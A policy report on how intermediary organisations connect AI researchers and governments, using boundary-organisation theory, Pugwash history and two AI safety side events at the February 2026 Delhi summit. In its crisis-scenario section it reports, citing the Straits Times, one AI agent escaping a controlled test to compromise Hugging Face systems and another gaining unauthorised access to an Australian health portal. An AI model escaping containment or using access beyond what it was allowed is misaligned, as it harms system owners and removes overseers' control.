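# How civil-society and regional AI safety organisations connect governments with AI researchers

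## What it takes to connect AI researchers with governments

Intermediary organisations in AI safety connect AI researchers with governments but belong to neither. They include non-profits, university centres and professional associations. Their staff bring officials and scientists together, pass questions and findings between them, explain technical results in terms a ministry can use, and train civil servants. Several of these organisations are only a few years old because the demand for them is recent. Nearly every government now has to decide what to do about the most capable AI systems, which are built by a small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese.

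### AI safety, its institutes and its summits

"AI safety" has a narrow sense and a wide one. The narrow sense is preventing the most advanced systems from causing disasters, for instance by escaping human control. The wide sense also includes everyday reliability, fairness, transparency and accountability. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a joint report of the non-profit AI Safety Asia and the Brookings Institution, defines AI safety widely, as the design, deployment, governance, control and use of AI in ways that prevent unintended harm. It distinguishes this from AI security, the protection of AI systems against attack and manipulation. It also separates catastrophic risks, which are improbable but could go as far as human extinction, from societal risks such as job losses and disinformation, which are more likely and more ordinary. An official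 worried about deepfakes and a researcher worried about loss of control may therefore both come to a meeting on AI safety expecting to discuss different things.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Its staff run evaluations, in which they give a model a set of tasks, such as finding a flaw in software, and measure how far it gets. Britain and the United States both announced institutes around the first AI summit, in November 2023, and have since renamed them. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American center still convenes an international network of such institutes, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

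The AI summits are the main occasions for governments to discuss AI with one another and with the companies. In the podcast conversation *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discusses the first four summits, all of which he attended. The first, at Bletchley Park in England, was a closed event about risk. Cuéllar says participants worried that someone might use a model to develop a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. At Seoul, in May 2024, companies made voluntary commitments on testing and risk thresholds. The Paris summit, in February 2025, shifted the focus to investment and economic opportunity, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. The Delhi summit, in February 2026, admitted hundreds of thousands of people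 from the public, and people on the convention floor talked about crop yields, public services and jobs. Switzerland is to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

Days before the first summit in the series opened at Bletchley, more than a hundred organisations and individuals wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, calling it a missed opportunity. Britain's Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. The signatories objected that large technology companies had seats while the workers and communities already affected by AI did not. They also thought the agenda favoured distant dangers over present ones, such as dismissal by algorithm. Most Southeast Asian governments were absent too. The Delhi summit was far more open, but a pass to the exhibition halls did not let anyone help draft the declaration. Non-governmental groups do most of their summit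 work at side events, which are held at or around a summit but are not part of the governments' negotiation.

### What ministries and researchers lack

Most ministries cannot do what an AI safety institute does. Chua and colleagues found that, in Southeast Asia, Singapore had a government entity devoted to AI policy and an internationally recognised research centre. Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam had taken first steps towards state-backed safety research, while Myanmar was in a civil war and Timor-Leste was still building basic infrastructure. Officials with little time put off safety policy because the economic promise of AI looks more certain to them than the science of its risks. When such a ministry receives a developer's evaluation report, its officials cannot repeat the test and may not be able to tell whether a reassuring score means that the model is safe or that the test was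 poor. Specialists struggle with this too. Brookings reported that discussions in Delhi dwelt on models that outgrow existing benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

Researchers, by contrast, understand the test but seldom know which ministry is drafting a rule, when the draft closes to changes, or what a delegation has authority to accept. Even a good paper won't reach negotiators unless someone brings it to them.

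Few people have both the technical and the administrative knowledge needed to turn a promise to test into a procedure that an official can check. The Seoul commitments left that work undone. Cuéllar called them a good start but complained that their language was too general. Companies promised testing without settling which tests they would run, how much outsiders would take part, what results they would publish, or to whom they would report a serious incident.

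Intermediaries do three jobs. The first is convening meetings, which means choosing the topic, participants, place and rules, and making the meeting happen. A convener's power comes from deciding whom to invite. Between September 2024 and March 2025, AI Safety Asia ran six roundtables with more than 30 panellists and over 1,000 participants, with every country in Southeast Asia represented.

The second is translating findings, and the best-documented example comes from farming. American county extension agents turn university scientists' general results into advice for a particular place, and they carry farmers' questions back to the scientists. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000) studied these agents on the High Plains in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*. A counterpart in AI would tell a health ministry in Phnom Penh what an English-language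 benchmark score means for a medical chatbot that answers in Khmer.

Training officials, or capacity-building, equips them to judge for themselves and can involve tools as well as courses. UNESCO, an intergovernmental body and so not an intermediary as this report uses the term, offers governments a method for assessing how ready they are to develop and govern AI. Indonesia and the Philippines have used it in shaping policy.

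### Four older ideas about experts and power

None of this is unique to AI. Sociologists and political scientists have studied the relationship between science and government for decades, mostly in environmental policy, and four of their ideas are useful for judging the new organisations.

Guston and colleagues define a boundary organisation by three criteria. It gives people the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, to make things that both scientists and policymakers can use for their own purposes, such as a computer model of a shrinking aquifer. Both groups take part in its work, along with professionals who mediate between them. And it has a distinct line of accountability to each side. This last criterion draws on principal-agent theory, which studies how one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent). The principal cannot fully observe what the agent knows and does,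 so it relies on incentives and monitoring. A boundary organisation has two sets of principals and survives by satisfying both. For example, a university employs a county extension agent, but an elected county committee helps to set the agent's priorities and can recommend hiring or dismissal.

Answering to two sides can help an organisation stay neutral, but it does not guarantee its survival. The Office of Technology Assessment, which analysed technical questions for the US Congress, had Democrats and Republicans on its board and a reputation for balance with both. A new Republican majority abolished it in 1995 to save money. The theory began as a hypothesis, which the workshop explored through five cases but did not formally test. Miller (2001) argued in *Hybrid Management* that it needed refocusing for global politics, which are more complex and contested. Accountability is the hardest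 criterion for AI intermediaries to meet. Ministers may enjoy a non-profit's events, but if no ministry can commission, correct or stop its work, it answers to one side at most, and perhaps only to its donors.

Haas's idea concerns networks of people. An epistemic community, as Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defined it, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share four things:

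- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and hence about which policies would lead to which results;
- standards for judging what counts as valid knowledge in their field;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices directed at the problem in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

Governments turn to such experts when they are uncertain. When they faced a possible hole in the ozone layer, they needed to know how the chemistry worked and what a given measure would do, more than they needed guesses about one another's intentions. Experts who could explain this helped states work out their own interests, and those who then took posts in ministries and international secretariats made that influence last. Haas also described its limits. In the postwar economic settlement between Britain and the United States, agreement among experts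 mattered only in areas that were not politically contested, and the distribution of power among states still decided how far governments followed expert preferences.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the concept of epistemic communities had hardly developed since the original volume and that most research applied it narrowly, to groups of scientists. AI safety researchers fit the concept only in part. Many share values and a policy aim, but they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how it would happen, and their tests are still immature. They therefore meet Haas's second and third conditions less fully than the ozone chemists did.

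*Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke's summary of his book *The Honest Broker*, distinguishes two roles an expert can take when advising officials. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single preferred outcome, while an honest broker tries to clarify or widen it. In the book's example, repeated in a review in American Scientist, a visitor asks where to eat. The advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant, while the honest broker provides information on them all. Pielke regards advocacy as healthy in a democracy and objects only to stealth issue advocates, who present their cause as pure science. He also thinks honest brokering is very hard for one person, since everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant, so he would leave it to well-connected committees. In AI, an open campaign for a ban is plain issue advocacy, but an organisation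 that presents itself as a neutral host while picking speakers who favour one policy is more questionable.

The last idea is a set of three tests for the advice itself, which *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) draws from studies of water management, farm research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries. Advice is credible if its users think it technically sound, salient if it bears on a choice they face and arrives in time, and legitimate if they think the process was fair and respected the views and interests at stake. All three are judgements by a particular audience, so a report that passes in London may fail in Jakarta. Advice must reach a minimum on each test, and exceeding it on one does not make up for falling short on another.

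Earlier efforts to inform governments about science show what can go wrong. The parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it addressed questions that held little interest for them. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries questioned the process because it included so few of their own scientists. The Health Effects Institute, an American body funded equally by the environmental regulator and the car industry, did high-quality research, but a 1993 National Academy of Sciences review found that the work was not relevant or timely enough.

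Doing better on one test can mean doing worse on another. When officials help choose the questions, the answers become more salient, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the science. The conflict is sharp in AI because the people who know most about a model often work for the company that sells it. Including them makes a meeting more credible but may make it less legitimate.

### Pugwash and the difficulty of proof

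Track-two dialogue is unofficial talk between experts from different countries, meant to inform official talks. The classic example is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. In July 1957, the businessman Cyrus Eaton hosted twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War and from non-aligned countries in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Members take part as individuals, not as representatives of governments (British Pugwash, *What is Pugwash?*).

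At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists worked out a scheme to help police a nuclear test ban using sealed "black boxes" of instruments that would record seismic activity remotely. British Pugwash (2025) says this meeting and the discussions after it influenced the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. But the treaty did not ban underground explosions, for which seismic instruments matter most, so the meeting, if it helped, probably did so more by keeping the conversation going than by supplying the device.

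The better-studied example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, a case study that relies heavily on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, examines each step by which scientists may have influenced the treaty. Before the dialogue began, American scientists had come to think on their own that missile defences would speed up the arms race and reward whoever struck first. There is strong evidence that they then persuaded Soviet colleagues: the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. It is less clear whether the Soviet scientists pressed the argument on Leonid Brezhnev and the other leaders. They had the access, but hardly any record of a direct appeal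 survives. It is also uncertain whether the argument decided the matter. The leaders wanted an arms-control success, and they may already have concluded that missile defence would not work, in which case they gave up little by limiting it. The case study rates this explanation about as likely as Evangelista's, in which the scientists' concerns were crucial.

Such a chain becomes less certain with each link. If each of four links had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 41 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Other assessments are more favourable. A literature review by the Urban Institute, as *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* summarises it, found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a key role in both treaties. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, are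 more cautious, because many of the records remain classified and informal diplomacy by its nature leaves little trace. They think that Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced policy directly. Its influence remains uncertain even though it is the most celebrated track-two dialogue and has been studied for half a century.

### Four steps of effect

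The effects an intermediary may have fall into four successive steps: people attend an event, a text is produced, a government makes a commitment, and the commitment is carried out. Each step involves more people than the last, and the intermediary's own contribution becomes harder to isolate.

Attendance is the easiest result to credit to an organiser, because the organiser sent the invitations, but even the count can be uncertain. Brookings put attendance at the Delhi summit at 300,000, while Singh and Cuéllar put it at half a million. A guest list is also little evidence of whether the same people would have met without the event.

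Readers can inspect a text, and its drafters usually put their names to it. But several organisations may have drafted it together, and it may state only what the signatories already believed.

It is hard to trace a government's commitment to an intermediary's work because there are many other possible explanations. Ministers also listen to their own advisers, allies, companies and voters, mostly in private. The United States signed the Delhi declaration after refusing to sign the Paris one, and Brookings drew attention to the Delhi declaration's "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. The host of a side event would find it hard to show that a panel had influenced the decision more than that wording did. Advice also tends to get through when leaders already lean towards it, which is when they might have acted without it. The researchers whom Haas brought together partly addressed these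 problems by comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not, and by comparing policymakers in the same country before and after the community's involvement. AI intermediaries seldom offer either comparison.

Carrying out a commitment takes budgets, agencies and years, and often the cooperation of companies. Some of the promises made at Seoul are so loose that an outsider may not be able to tell whether anyone has kept them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was more precise, allowing each side two missile-defence sites and, from 1974, only one. It stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002, when the Soviet Union no longer existed. Whatever Pugwash scientists had once told Brezhnev explains little about why the treaty lasted so long or why it ended.

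## Two sessions on AI safety at the Delhi summit of February 2026

Two sessions at the Delhi summit dealt with how governments should work together on AI safety. On 17 February 2026, AI Safety Asia held a 55-minute closed-door meeting with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a scientific and professional society. Three days later, AI Safety Connect brought ministers from Singapore and Malaysia together on stage with the head of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both were side events, though each was on the summit's official programme. The first is easier to judge against its own aims, because AI Safety Asia had publicly asked for funding for it and had written down what would count as success.

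### The plan and its price

The plan appears in AI Safety Asia's *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a proposal on Manifund, a website where projects publicly ask donors for money. Senior Asian officials and technical experts would already be in Delhi, so a small organisation could bring them together cheaply. AI Safety Asia wanted to use the occasion to move from general principles to practical ways of responding to an AI crisis. It offered a ministerial-level session, two or three private follow-up calls with interested governments or institutions, and a confidential memo of two to four pages, to be sent to participants within ten business days.

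The proposal listed at least eight contributions in 55 minutes, an average of less than seven minutes each, even without audience questions. The session would begin with an opening statement and a keynote on the leadership and legitimacy of the Global South, followed by three short talks on policy, capacity-building and diplomacy. Respondents from other parts of the world would speak next, and a senior official would close with a call for lasting next steps. The proposal also announced a keynote by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who directs CHAI, on AI red lines, the campaign for worldwide prohibitions on certain uses and behaviours of AI. In the last minutes, participants could express interest in further work, and AI Safety Asia would schedule calls with them within two weeks.

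AI Safety Asia put the cost of the session and the follow-up at $60,000, with $30,000 for staff and contractors, $27,500 for programme activities and $2,500 for overhead. It offered a finer breakdown only on request, so the public figures do not show how much was for the hour in Delhi and how much was for the calls and the memo. The organisation hoped to end up with three or four proposals that governments or institutions were helping to design, which works out at $15,000 to $20,000 per proposal.

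For $100,000, AI Safety Asia would also support a reception on 18 February for the launch of the International AI Safety Report. The Canadian High Commission was providing the venue and core logistics, so the extra $40,000 was for AI Safety Asia's own staff time and travel. This looks expensive, because it raised the budget by two-thirds for one evening in a free venue. AI Safety Asia argued that a reception would bring in more senior officials, in a setting where they trusted one another, and would lead to follow-up that an ordinary summit session does not produce.

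At the end of January, a little over two weeks before the session, JueYan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) offered $100,000, the whole of the larger sum. The fund pools money from several donors to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Its managers designed it to act fast, whereas a foundation with quarterly grant rounds would have been too late to help. It has raised more than $30 million, and since 2024 it has given about $4.6 million to 46 projects through Manifund. Those grants average about $100,000, so this one was of ordinary size for the fund. The money also depended on a signed agreement and on Manifund's approval. AI Safety Asia had already described its activities as confirmed when it asked for funding, which means that it had committed to a session without knowing who would pay.

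### Who was on the panel

The list of speakers changed between the proposal, the registration form (AI Safety Asia's *AI Crisis Diplomacy*) and the press release of 2 March (AI Safety Asia, 2026).

| Speaker | Funding proposal | Registration form | Press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, CHAI | yes | yes | yes |
| Wan Sie Lee, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | yes | yes | yes |
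| Azizjon Azimi, founding chair of Tajikistan's AI council | yes | yes | yes |
| Alejandro Reyes, University of Hong Kong | yes | as moderator | as moderator |
| Nezar Patria, Indonesia's digital vice minister | yes | no | no |
| Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, Denmark's tech ambassador | no | yes | no |
| Yuko Harayama, Tokyo support centre of the Global Partnership on AI | no | yes | yes |
| Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador-at-large | no | yes, by video | yes |

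Patria was the only speaker on any of the lists with a current ministerial title. After he left the line-up, a session that AI Safety Asia had pitched as ministerial had no serving minister on its panel, although Tang had been Taiwan's first digital minister. AI Safety Asia did not publish the reasons for the changes, and scheduling conflicts may have caused them. It did not publish an audience list either, so ministers may have attended.

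Officials such as Lee, who is responsible for AI governance and safety at her agency, may be more useful than a minister for setting up contacts between regulators, because they would use those contacts themselves. But such officials can seldom make commitments for their governments, and AI Safety Asia had aimed to win a senior decision-maker's backing for at least one proposal. Patria's absence also left Singapore, which already had more capacity in AI safety than any of its neighbours, as the only Southeast Asian country on the panel.

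AI Safety Asia named AI Safety Connect as a partner in the proposal but afterwards credited only CHAI and IASEAI. Reyes, who moderated the session, was also AI Safety Asia's chief strategy officer, though the proposal listed only his university affiliation.

### Three crises and the case for a hotline

The panel discussed three scenarios, according to AI Safety Asia. In one, a deepfake crosses a border and damages relations between two countries before anyone can show it is false. In another, a cyberattack that relies on AI spreads across jurisdictions. In the last, an autonomous system operates infrastructure in one country, runs on computers in a second and affects a third.

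The last case shows the gap most clearly, because the government whose citizens suffer the harm has no authority over the operator or the data centre. Officials in the other two countries could order a shutdown, but they may not know that anything is wrong, and officials in the affected country may not know which office to call. Better detection would not solve this, because the people who detect the fault work for a different state from those who can stop it.

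AI Safety Asia argues that diplomats don't have to invent crisis cooperation for AI, because governments already cooperate in emergencies such as pandemics and cyberattacks. But diplomats lack a working channel between the people in each country who evaluate AI systems, and joint testing can help to create one. Evaluators who have tested a model together come to trust one another. When one of them later sees something alarming, they can call a colleague abroad, compare evidence and check the facts before politicians react. This takes repeated contact, so joint testing has to begin before a crisis.

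In the press release, AI Safety Asia also responds to the complaint that AI changes too fast to regulate. Governments regulate aviation, nuclear power and medicines by deciding how much risk is acceptable and requiring manufacturers to prove that their products stay within that limit. AI Safety Asia wants the same for AI, together with credible rules on liability. This approach depends on measuring the risk, but the tests for advanced AI models are far less mature than those for aircraft. AI Safety Asia attributed no views to particular speakers, so readers cannot tell whether Lee or Azimi agreed with the argument or whether anyone objected.

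Only Tang's contribution is public in full (Tang, 2026). Tang argued that diplomats take years to agree on a text, while automated systems can do damage in moments. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Tang proposed a regional liaison network for AI crises, a "technical hotline". It would build on FIRST, a worldwide network of teams that respond to computer security incidents, and APCERT, a similar framework for the Asia-Pacific. Governments could widen the mandates of these bodies, place AI specialists inside them, or set up separate contact points that connect to them.

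Tang also described what a government can do at home. In Taiwan, official text messages come from the short number 111 and show the agency's name and the last three digits of the recipient's phone number. This lets citizens tell real warnings from fake ones, which matters most when a deepfake is already circulating. For public debate, Tang recommended tools such as Polis, where people can agree or disagree with a statement but cannot reply to it. The software can then identify statements that are acceptable to people on opposing sides.

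According to Tang, the liaison network would need technical trust but not political alignment. This is convincing for a wave of voice-cloning fraud, in which every country is a victim and none loses by sharing what it knows. It is less convincing for the deepfake scenario, because a government that suspects its neighbour of having made the video is unlikely to let a technician send over the evidence without asking a superior. That would bring back the delay the hotline was meant to remove.

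Such scenarios became less hypothetical later in the year. The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) describes two cases involving agents from the American company OpenAI. One agent broke out of a controlled test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and another gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. By September a Singaporean minister of state was calling for incident reporting and for channels that stay open even between rivals. The United States and China agreed on an emergency channel, but in October Phar and Li's *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (2026) argued that this would not protect Southeast Asia from collateral damage. Their appeal to ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, suggests that nobody had yet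 built the kind of network Tang had described eight months earlier.

### What became of the follow-up

The session took place, and AI Safety Asia published a press release about it. The release does not mention follow-up calls, the memo, any proposal being designed with a government, or a senior official's support for one. No later public record of any of these has been found.

This does not prove that they never happened. Ten business days from 17 February ended on 3 March, the day after the press release, so AI Safety Asia still had a day to send the memo and arrange the calls. Both were meant to be private, and AISTOF may well have received a report that outsiders have not seen. For the jointly designed proposals, however, AI Safety Asia had in mind pilots, or working groups with named leaders. If a government had gone ahead with one, it would probably have left some public trace by the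 end of 2026.

The targets were also weaker than they sound. A government can help design a proposal for months without adopting it, and AI Safety Asia itself would have judged whether an official's "buy-in" was real. Even if the project had met every target, governments would still have had to commit to the proposal and carry it out. AI Safety Asia claimed a wider effect, writing that its session and the reception showed the debate moving from whether to govern AI to how. But it had invited the speakers, most of whom have worked on governing AI for years, so their agreement on that point is little evidence of what sceptical ministries think.

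### AI Safety Connect and its panel of ministers

AI Safety Connect works more publicly. Just Security's *Cyrus Hodes*, an author page for one of the founders, describes it as a "Track 1.5" organisation, a term for meetings that mix serving officials with outsiders, halfway between official diplomacy and track-two dialogue. It meets every six months, at each AI summit and at the United Nations General Assembly. Its first meeting was in Paris in February 2025, and Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* covered its second, in New York that September. In Delhi it ran a full day of panels and demonstrations on 18 February, with speakers including people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Amazon Web Services, and a session on industry the next day. According to ANI's *Global Leaders Unite in Delhi to Forge AI Safety Cooperation Framework*,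 Hodes complained that safety kept disappearing from the titles of these gatherings and, he feared, from their agendas.

The session on 20 February was the last of the series. AI Safety Connect's event page, *International AI Safety Coordination*, advertised a ministerial-level briefing in a 200-seat hall at Bharat Mandapam, the summit venue. Anyone registered for the summit could attend. The page shows that 128 people "went", but this is probably the number of online sign-ups. The session's official standing is clearer than that of many side events, because NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, a blog post on an Indian government website, describes the panel as the closing dialogue of the summit's track on international AI safety coordination.

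IASEAI co-hosted this session too, so Russell spoke at both. The other co-host was the Digital Empowerment Foundation, an Indian non-profit. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), the organisers thanked Sympathico Ventures and the Future of Life Institute, among others, for money and support. Sympathico's founder, the former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe, moderated the panel, and the institute's co-founder Jaan Tallinn was one of its five panellists. Both have long experience of the subject, and nothing indicates that they bought their places. Still, Tallinn called for the most drastic policy of any panellist, a slowdown in the development of advanced AI, and the audience would have had reason to want his connection to a sponsor explained. The other four panellists, who spoke for governments or international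 organisations, did not take up his position.

Donahoe asked Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, which piece of shared safety infrastructure mattered most, and whether it should be an international centre for responding to incidents. Cormann chose transparency and incident reporting, and treated the centre as something that might develop from them. The first stage already exists under the Hiroshima Process, a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Twenty-five organisations in nine countries had filed reports on how they manage risk, which let outsiders compare them for the first time. Next, companies and governments would share information about failures and near misses in a common format. A centre could eventually pass alerts between governments and laboratories, and companies would not face legal or commercial penalties for reporting in good faith.

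This is close to what AI Safety Asia's panel had discussed three days earlier, but Tang wanted to start by connecting the people who respond to emergencies, while Cormann wanted to start by collecting comparable information, mostly from companies, and let the emergency function develop later. The hard part of Cormann's plan is the protection from penalties. Without it companies will keep quiet about near misses, but with too much of it they could use a report to escape responsibility for real harm, which is hard to reconcile with the liability rules that AI Safety Asia was asking for.

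Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, spoke about what it takes to turn a scientific finding into a rule. She gave an example from an earlier job in aviation. A large jet such as the A380 leaves so much turbulence behind it that the next aircraft must wait before taking off. Setting the length of that wait takes research, then trials and simulations, including ones for tropical thunderstorms, and then agreement with other countries, since an airline would struggle if every airport had a different rule. She said that small states do not build the leading AI models and often cannot set the terms, but that they can do this kind of work.

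Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, was more concerned about enforcement. He said standards and laws remain "strong on paper" if no agency can apply them. He wanted each ASEAN country to build such an agency first and then share its experience with the others. Sangbu Kim, the World Bank's vice-president for digital and AI, said poorer countries could not foresee new kinds of attack on their own and would have to learn from companies that employ "red teams" to attack their own systems.

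Tallinn thought all this missed the main danger. He was less worried about how countries use AI than about the race among a few laboratories to build systems more intelligent than people. Rules for deployment do not address that race, and he said investors no longer had much influence over it because the leading companies could always find money elsewhere. He wanted a general slowdown to prevent a catastrophe. Cormann had also said that it was sometimes right to pause, test and audit, but he meant occasional pauses to win public trust.

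Near the end, Donahoe asked all five panellists for a priority for the next year or two. Teo wanted an updated list of research priorities and better testing tools. Gobind wanted permanent institutions, and Kim wanted more spending on safety from the design stage onwards. Tallinn repeated his call to slow down and asked for more openness about what the companies know. Cormann declined to name a single measure, saying that work had to go ahead in every area. The panel did not try to agree on a statement. An hour was hardly long enough for that, and Donahoe said she wished they had had a day.

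In Delhi, Nicolas Miailhe, the other founder of AI Safety Connect, invited everyone to a further meeting in New York, which took place in September 2026. According to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), a Manila Times report, about 300 people, from heads of state to researchers, were invited to the meeting at the UN headquarters. The organisation has therefore kept its series of meetings going. ANI had reported that participants in Delhi were to bring a commitment, a pilot or a metric to the next conversation, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

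The other case is Singapore's. Teo told the side-event panel that work on a second edition of the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities in AI safety, would follow, she hoped within months. MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a factsheet that her ministry issued that day, includes a plan for a second International Scientific Exchange for AI Safety, the conference that had produced the first list. Her government held the second conference three months later, and Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, welcomed the participants on 18 May.

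The session deserves little credit for the plan, however. Singapore had evidently made it before the session began, and the factsheet presents it as part of Teo's visit to the summit and does not mention AI Safety Connect. Teo also discussed how to turn safety science into practical tools on a different panel that same day (Teo, 2026, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*), so Singapore had other places to announce the plan.

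### Are small meetings better than summits?

*Do AI summits work?* (2026), published on 18 February while the summit was under way, argues against relying on such events. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute that published it, thinks so crowded a gathering has too many agendas to produce a meaningful agreement on governance. It expects solutions to come from smaller meetings of experts, or of countries in one region, where people can work on a single problem and test an answer. A state good at building consensus, such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland, can then take the answer to a bigger gathering and win support for it. Chatham House therefore still sees a role for summits, and accepts that an imperfect one is better than none.

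The criticism of the summit itself has proved fairly accurate. Delegates came from over 100 countries, with more than 20 heads of state, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). But their declaration consisted of guiding principles and, as DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) points out, had no mechanisms for accountability or enforcement. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* likens the event to a trade show.

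The two sessions give less support to the claim for small meetings. AI Safety Asia's session was small, private, regional in outlook and full of experts, and it dealt with one well-defined problem, so it had almost everything that Chatham House recommends. AI Safety Connect's session was larger and open to anyone with a pass. On the public record, the private session did no better. That record is biased against private meetings, whose benefits may include phone calls that nobody reports, but Chatham House would need to show such benefits to make its case.

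Both sessions relied on the summit rather than offering an alternative to it. AI Safety Asia could work with $60,000 because the summit had already brought its guests to Delhi, and Cormann, Teo and Gobind were there for it too. Chatham House likewise helped to run an invitation-only roundtable on the sidelines, which Global Solutions Initiative's *Collective AI Governance* advertised. Chatham House therefore has some stake in the format it recommends, but also first-hand knowledge of it.

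Singapore offers better evidence for the argument. Its first scientific exchange, in 2025, brought together more than 100 experts from 11 countries and led to a published text, the Singapore Consensus. Singapore, India and Canada also chaired a working group on science before the Delhi summit. The group proposed a network of institutions that use AI in scientific research, and the summit endorsed it, according to MDDI. Chatham House describes this route from a small group to a large gathering, although it is much easier to agree on sharing research tools than on restricting a dangerous model. In both cases a government was in charge and the participants had something definite to finish. The two Delhi sessions had about an hour each and no text to agree on, which probably explains their modest results better than the number of people in the room does.

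Chatham House attached two warnings to its advice. The first was that small meetings can reproduce the inequalities of power that hamper large ones, and the shrinking Southeast Asian presence on AI Safety Asia's panel is a minor example. The second was that no meeting can get far on global rules without the United States and China, so a serious AI crisis may arrive before the rules do. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), published in March, made the second warning its main point, arguing that fast progress may be politically possible only once a crisis has made the harm from doing nothing too great to ignore. If so, the value of a session like AI Safety Asia's depends on how well it prepares participants for that crisis. An official in Singapore would need to know whom to call in Jakarta or Dushanbe, and what each of them had the authority to disclose. Nothing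 public indicates that the participants settled either point.

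## AI Safety Asia in Southeast Asia

AI Safety Asia had worked in Southeast Asia for more than a year before it took its crisis session to Delhi. Lyantoniette Chua and Edward Tsoi co-founded the non-profit in 2024. By August 2025, Supheakmungkol Sarin was executive director and Chua held a parallel post for strategy and global affairs. Its advisers include Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Hammam Riza, who represented Indonesia at the Bletchley summit.

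The organisation's work consists of convening, research and training. Its convening began with the six roundtables of 2024 and 2025, and it trains junior researchers and government staff through a 12-week fellowship. Its main research tool is the SEA AI Policy Observatory, an online collection of the region's AI policy documents. In mid-2025, according to Chua and colleagues, the observatory held at least 45 documents for Singapore, 23 for the Philippines, 18 for Indonesia, 17 for Thailand, 16 for Vietnam and 12 for Malaysia. Singapore is far ahead, but little else can be concluded from the counts because they include ASEAN-level documents and policies unrelated to safety. They also do not measure whether anyone carries out the policies. Indonesia's Satu Data programme, for example, was meant to improve government statistics but stalled because agencies applied it unevenly.

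AI Safety Asia also has a scenario-planning project. Paris Peace Forum's *RAISE SEA* (2025) describes a planned platform that would use AI to model disruptions such as an arms race, mass automation of jobs or an accident caused by a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Leaders would work through the scenarios in workshops and write "Preparedness Playbooks" for their countries. The description names no government that has taken part.

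### Southeast Asia's place in AI safety talks

Ee and Kraprayoon (2025) point out in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia’s expertise and engagement* that Singapore chaired a session at the Bletchley summit in 2023, while Thailand and Vietnam did not attend the summit. Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam, Cambodia and Timor-Leste joined Singapore at the Paris summit in 2025, but Brunei missed all of the first three summits. Chua and colleagues think that small administrations with more pressing problems may have had nobody to send. They do not attribute the absences to indifference, because several officials at their roundtables wanted their countries to take part. The same governments are more active in ASEAN, where Singapore leads a working group on AI governance.

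The usual argument for including the region is fairness, since its people will live with rules that others write. Ee and Kraprayoon add a technical reason. Criminal groups run large scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. A United Nations report estimated that hundreds of thousands of people worked in such centres, many of them trafficked. Americans lost an estimated $3.5 billion to these groups in 2023. To judge how much a new model would help a scammer, an evaluator in London has to know how the scammers work, what they already do well and what holds them back. People in the region are more likely to know this.

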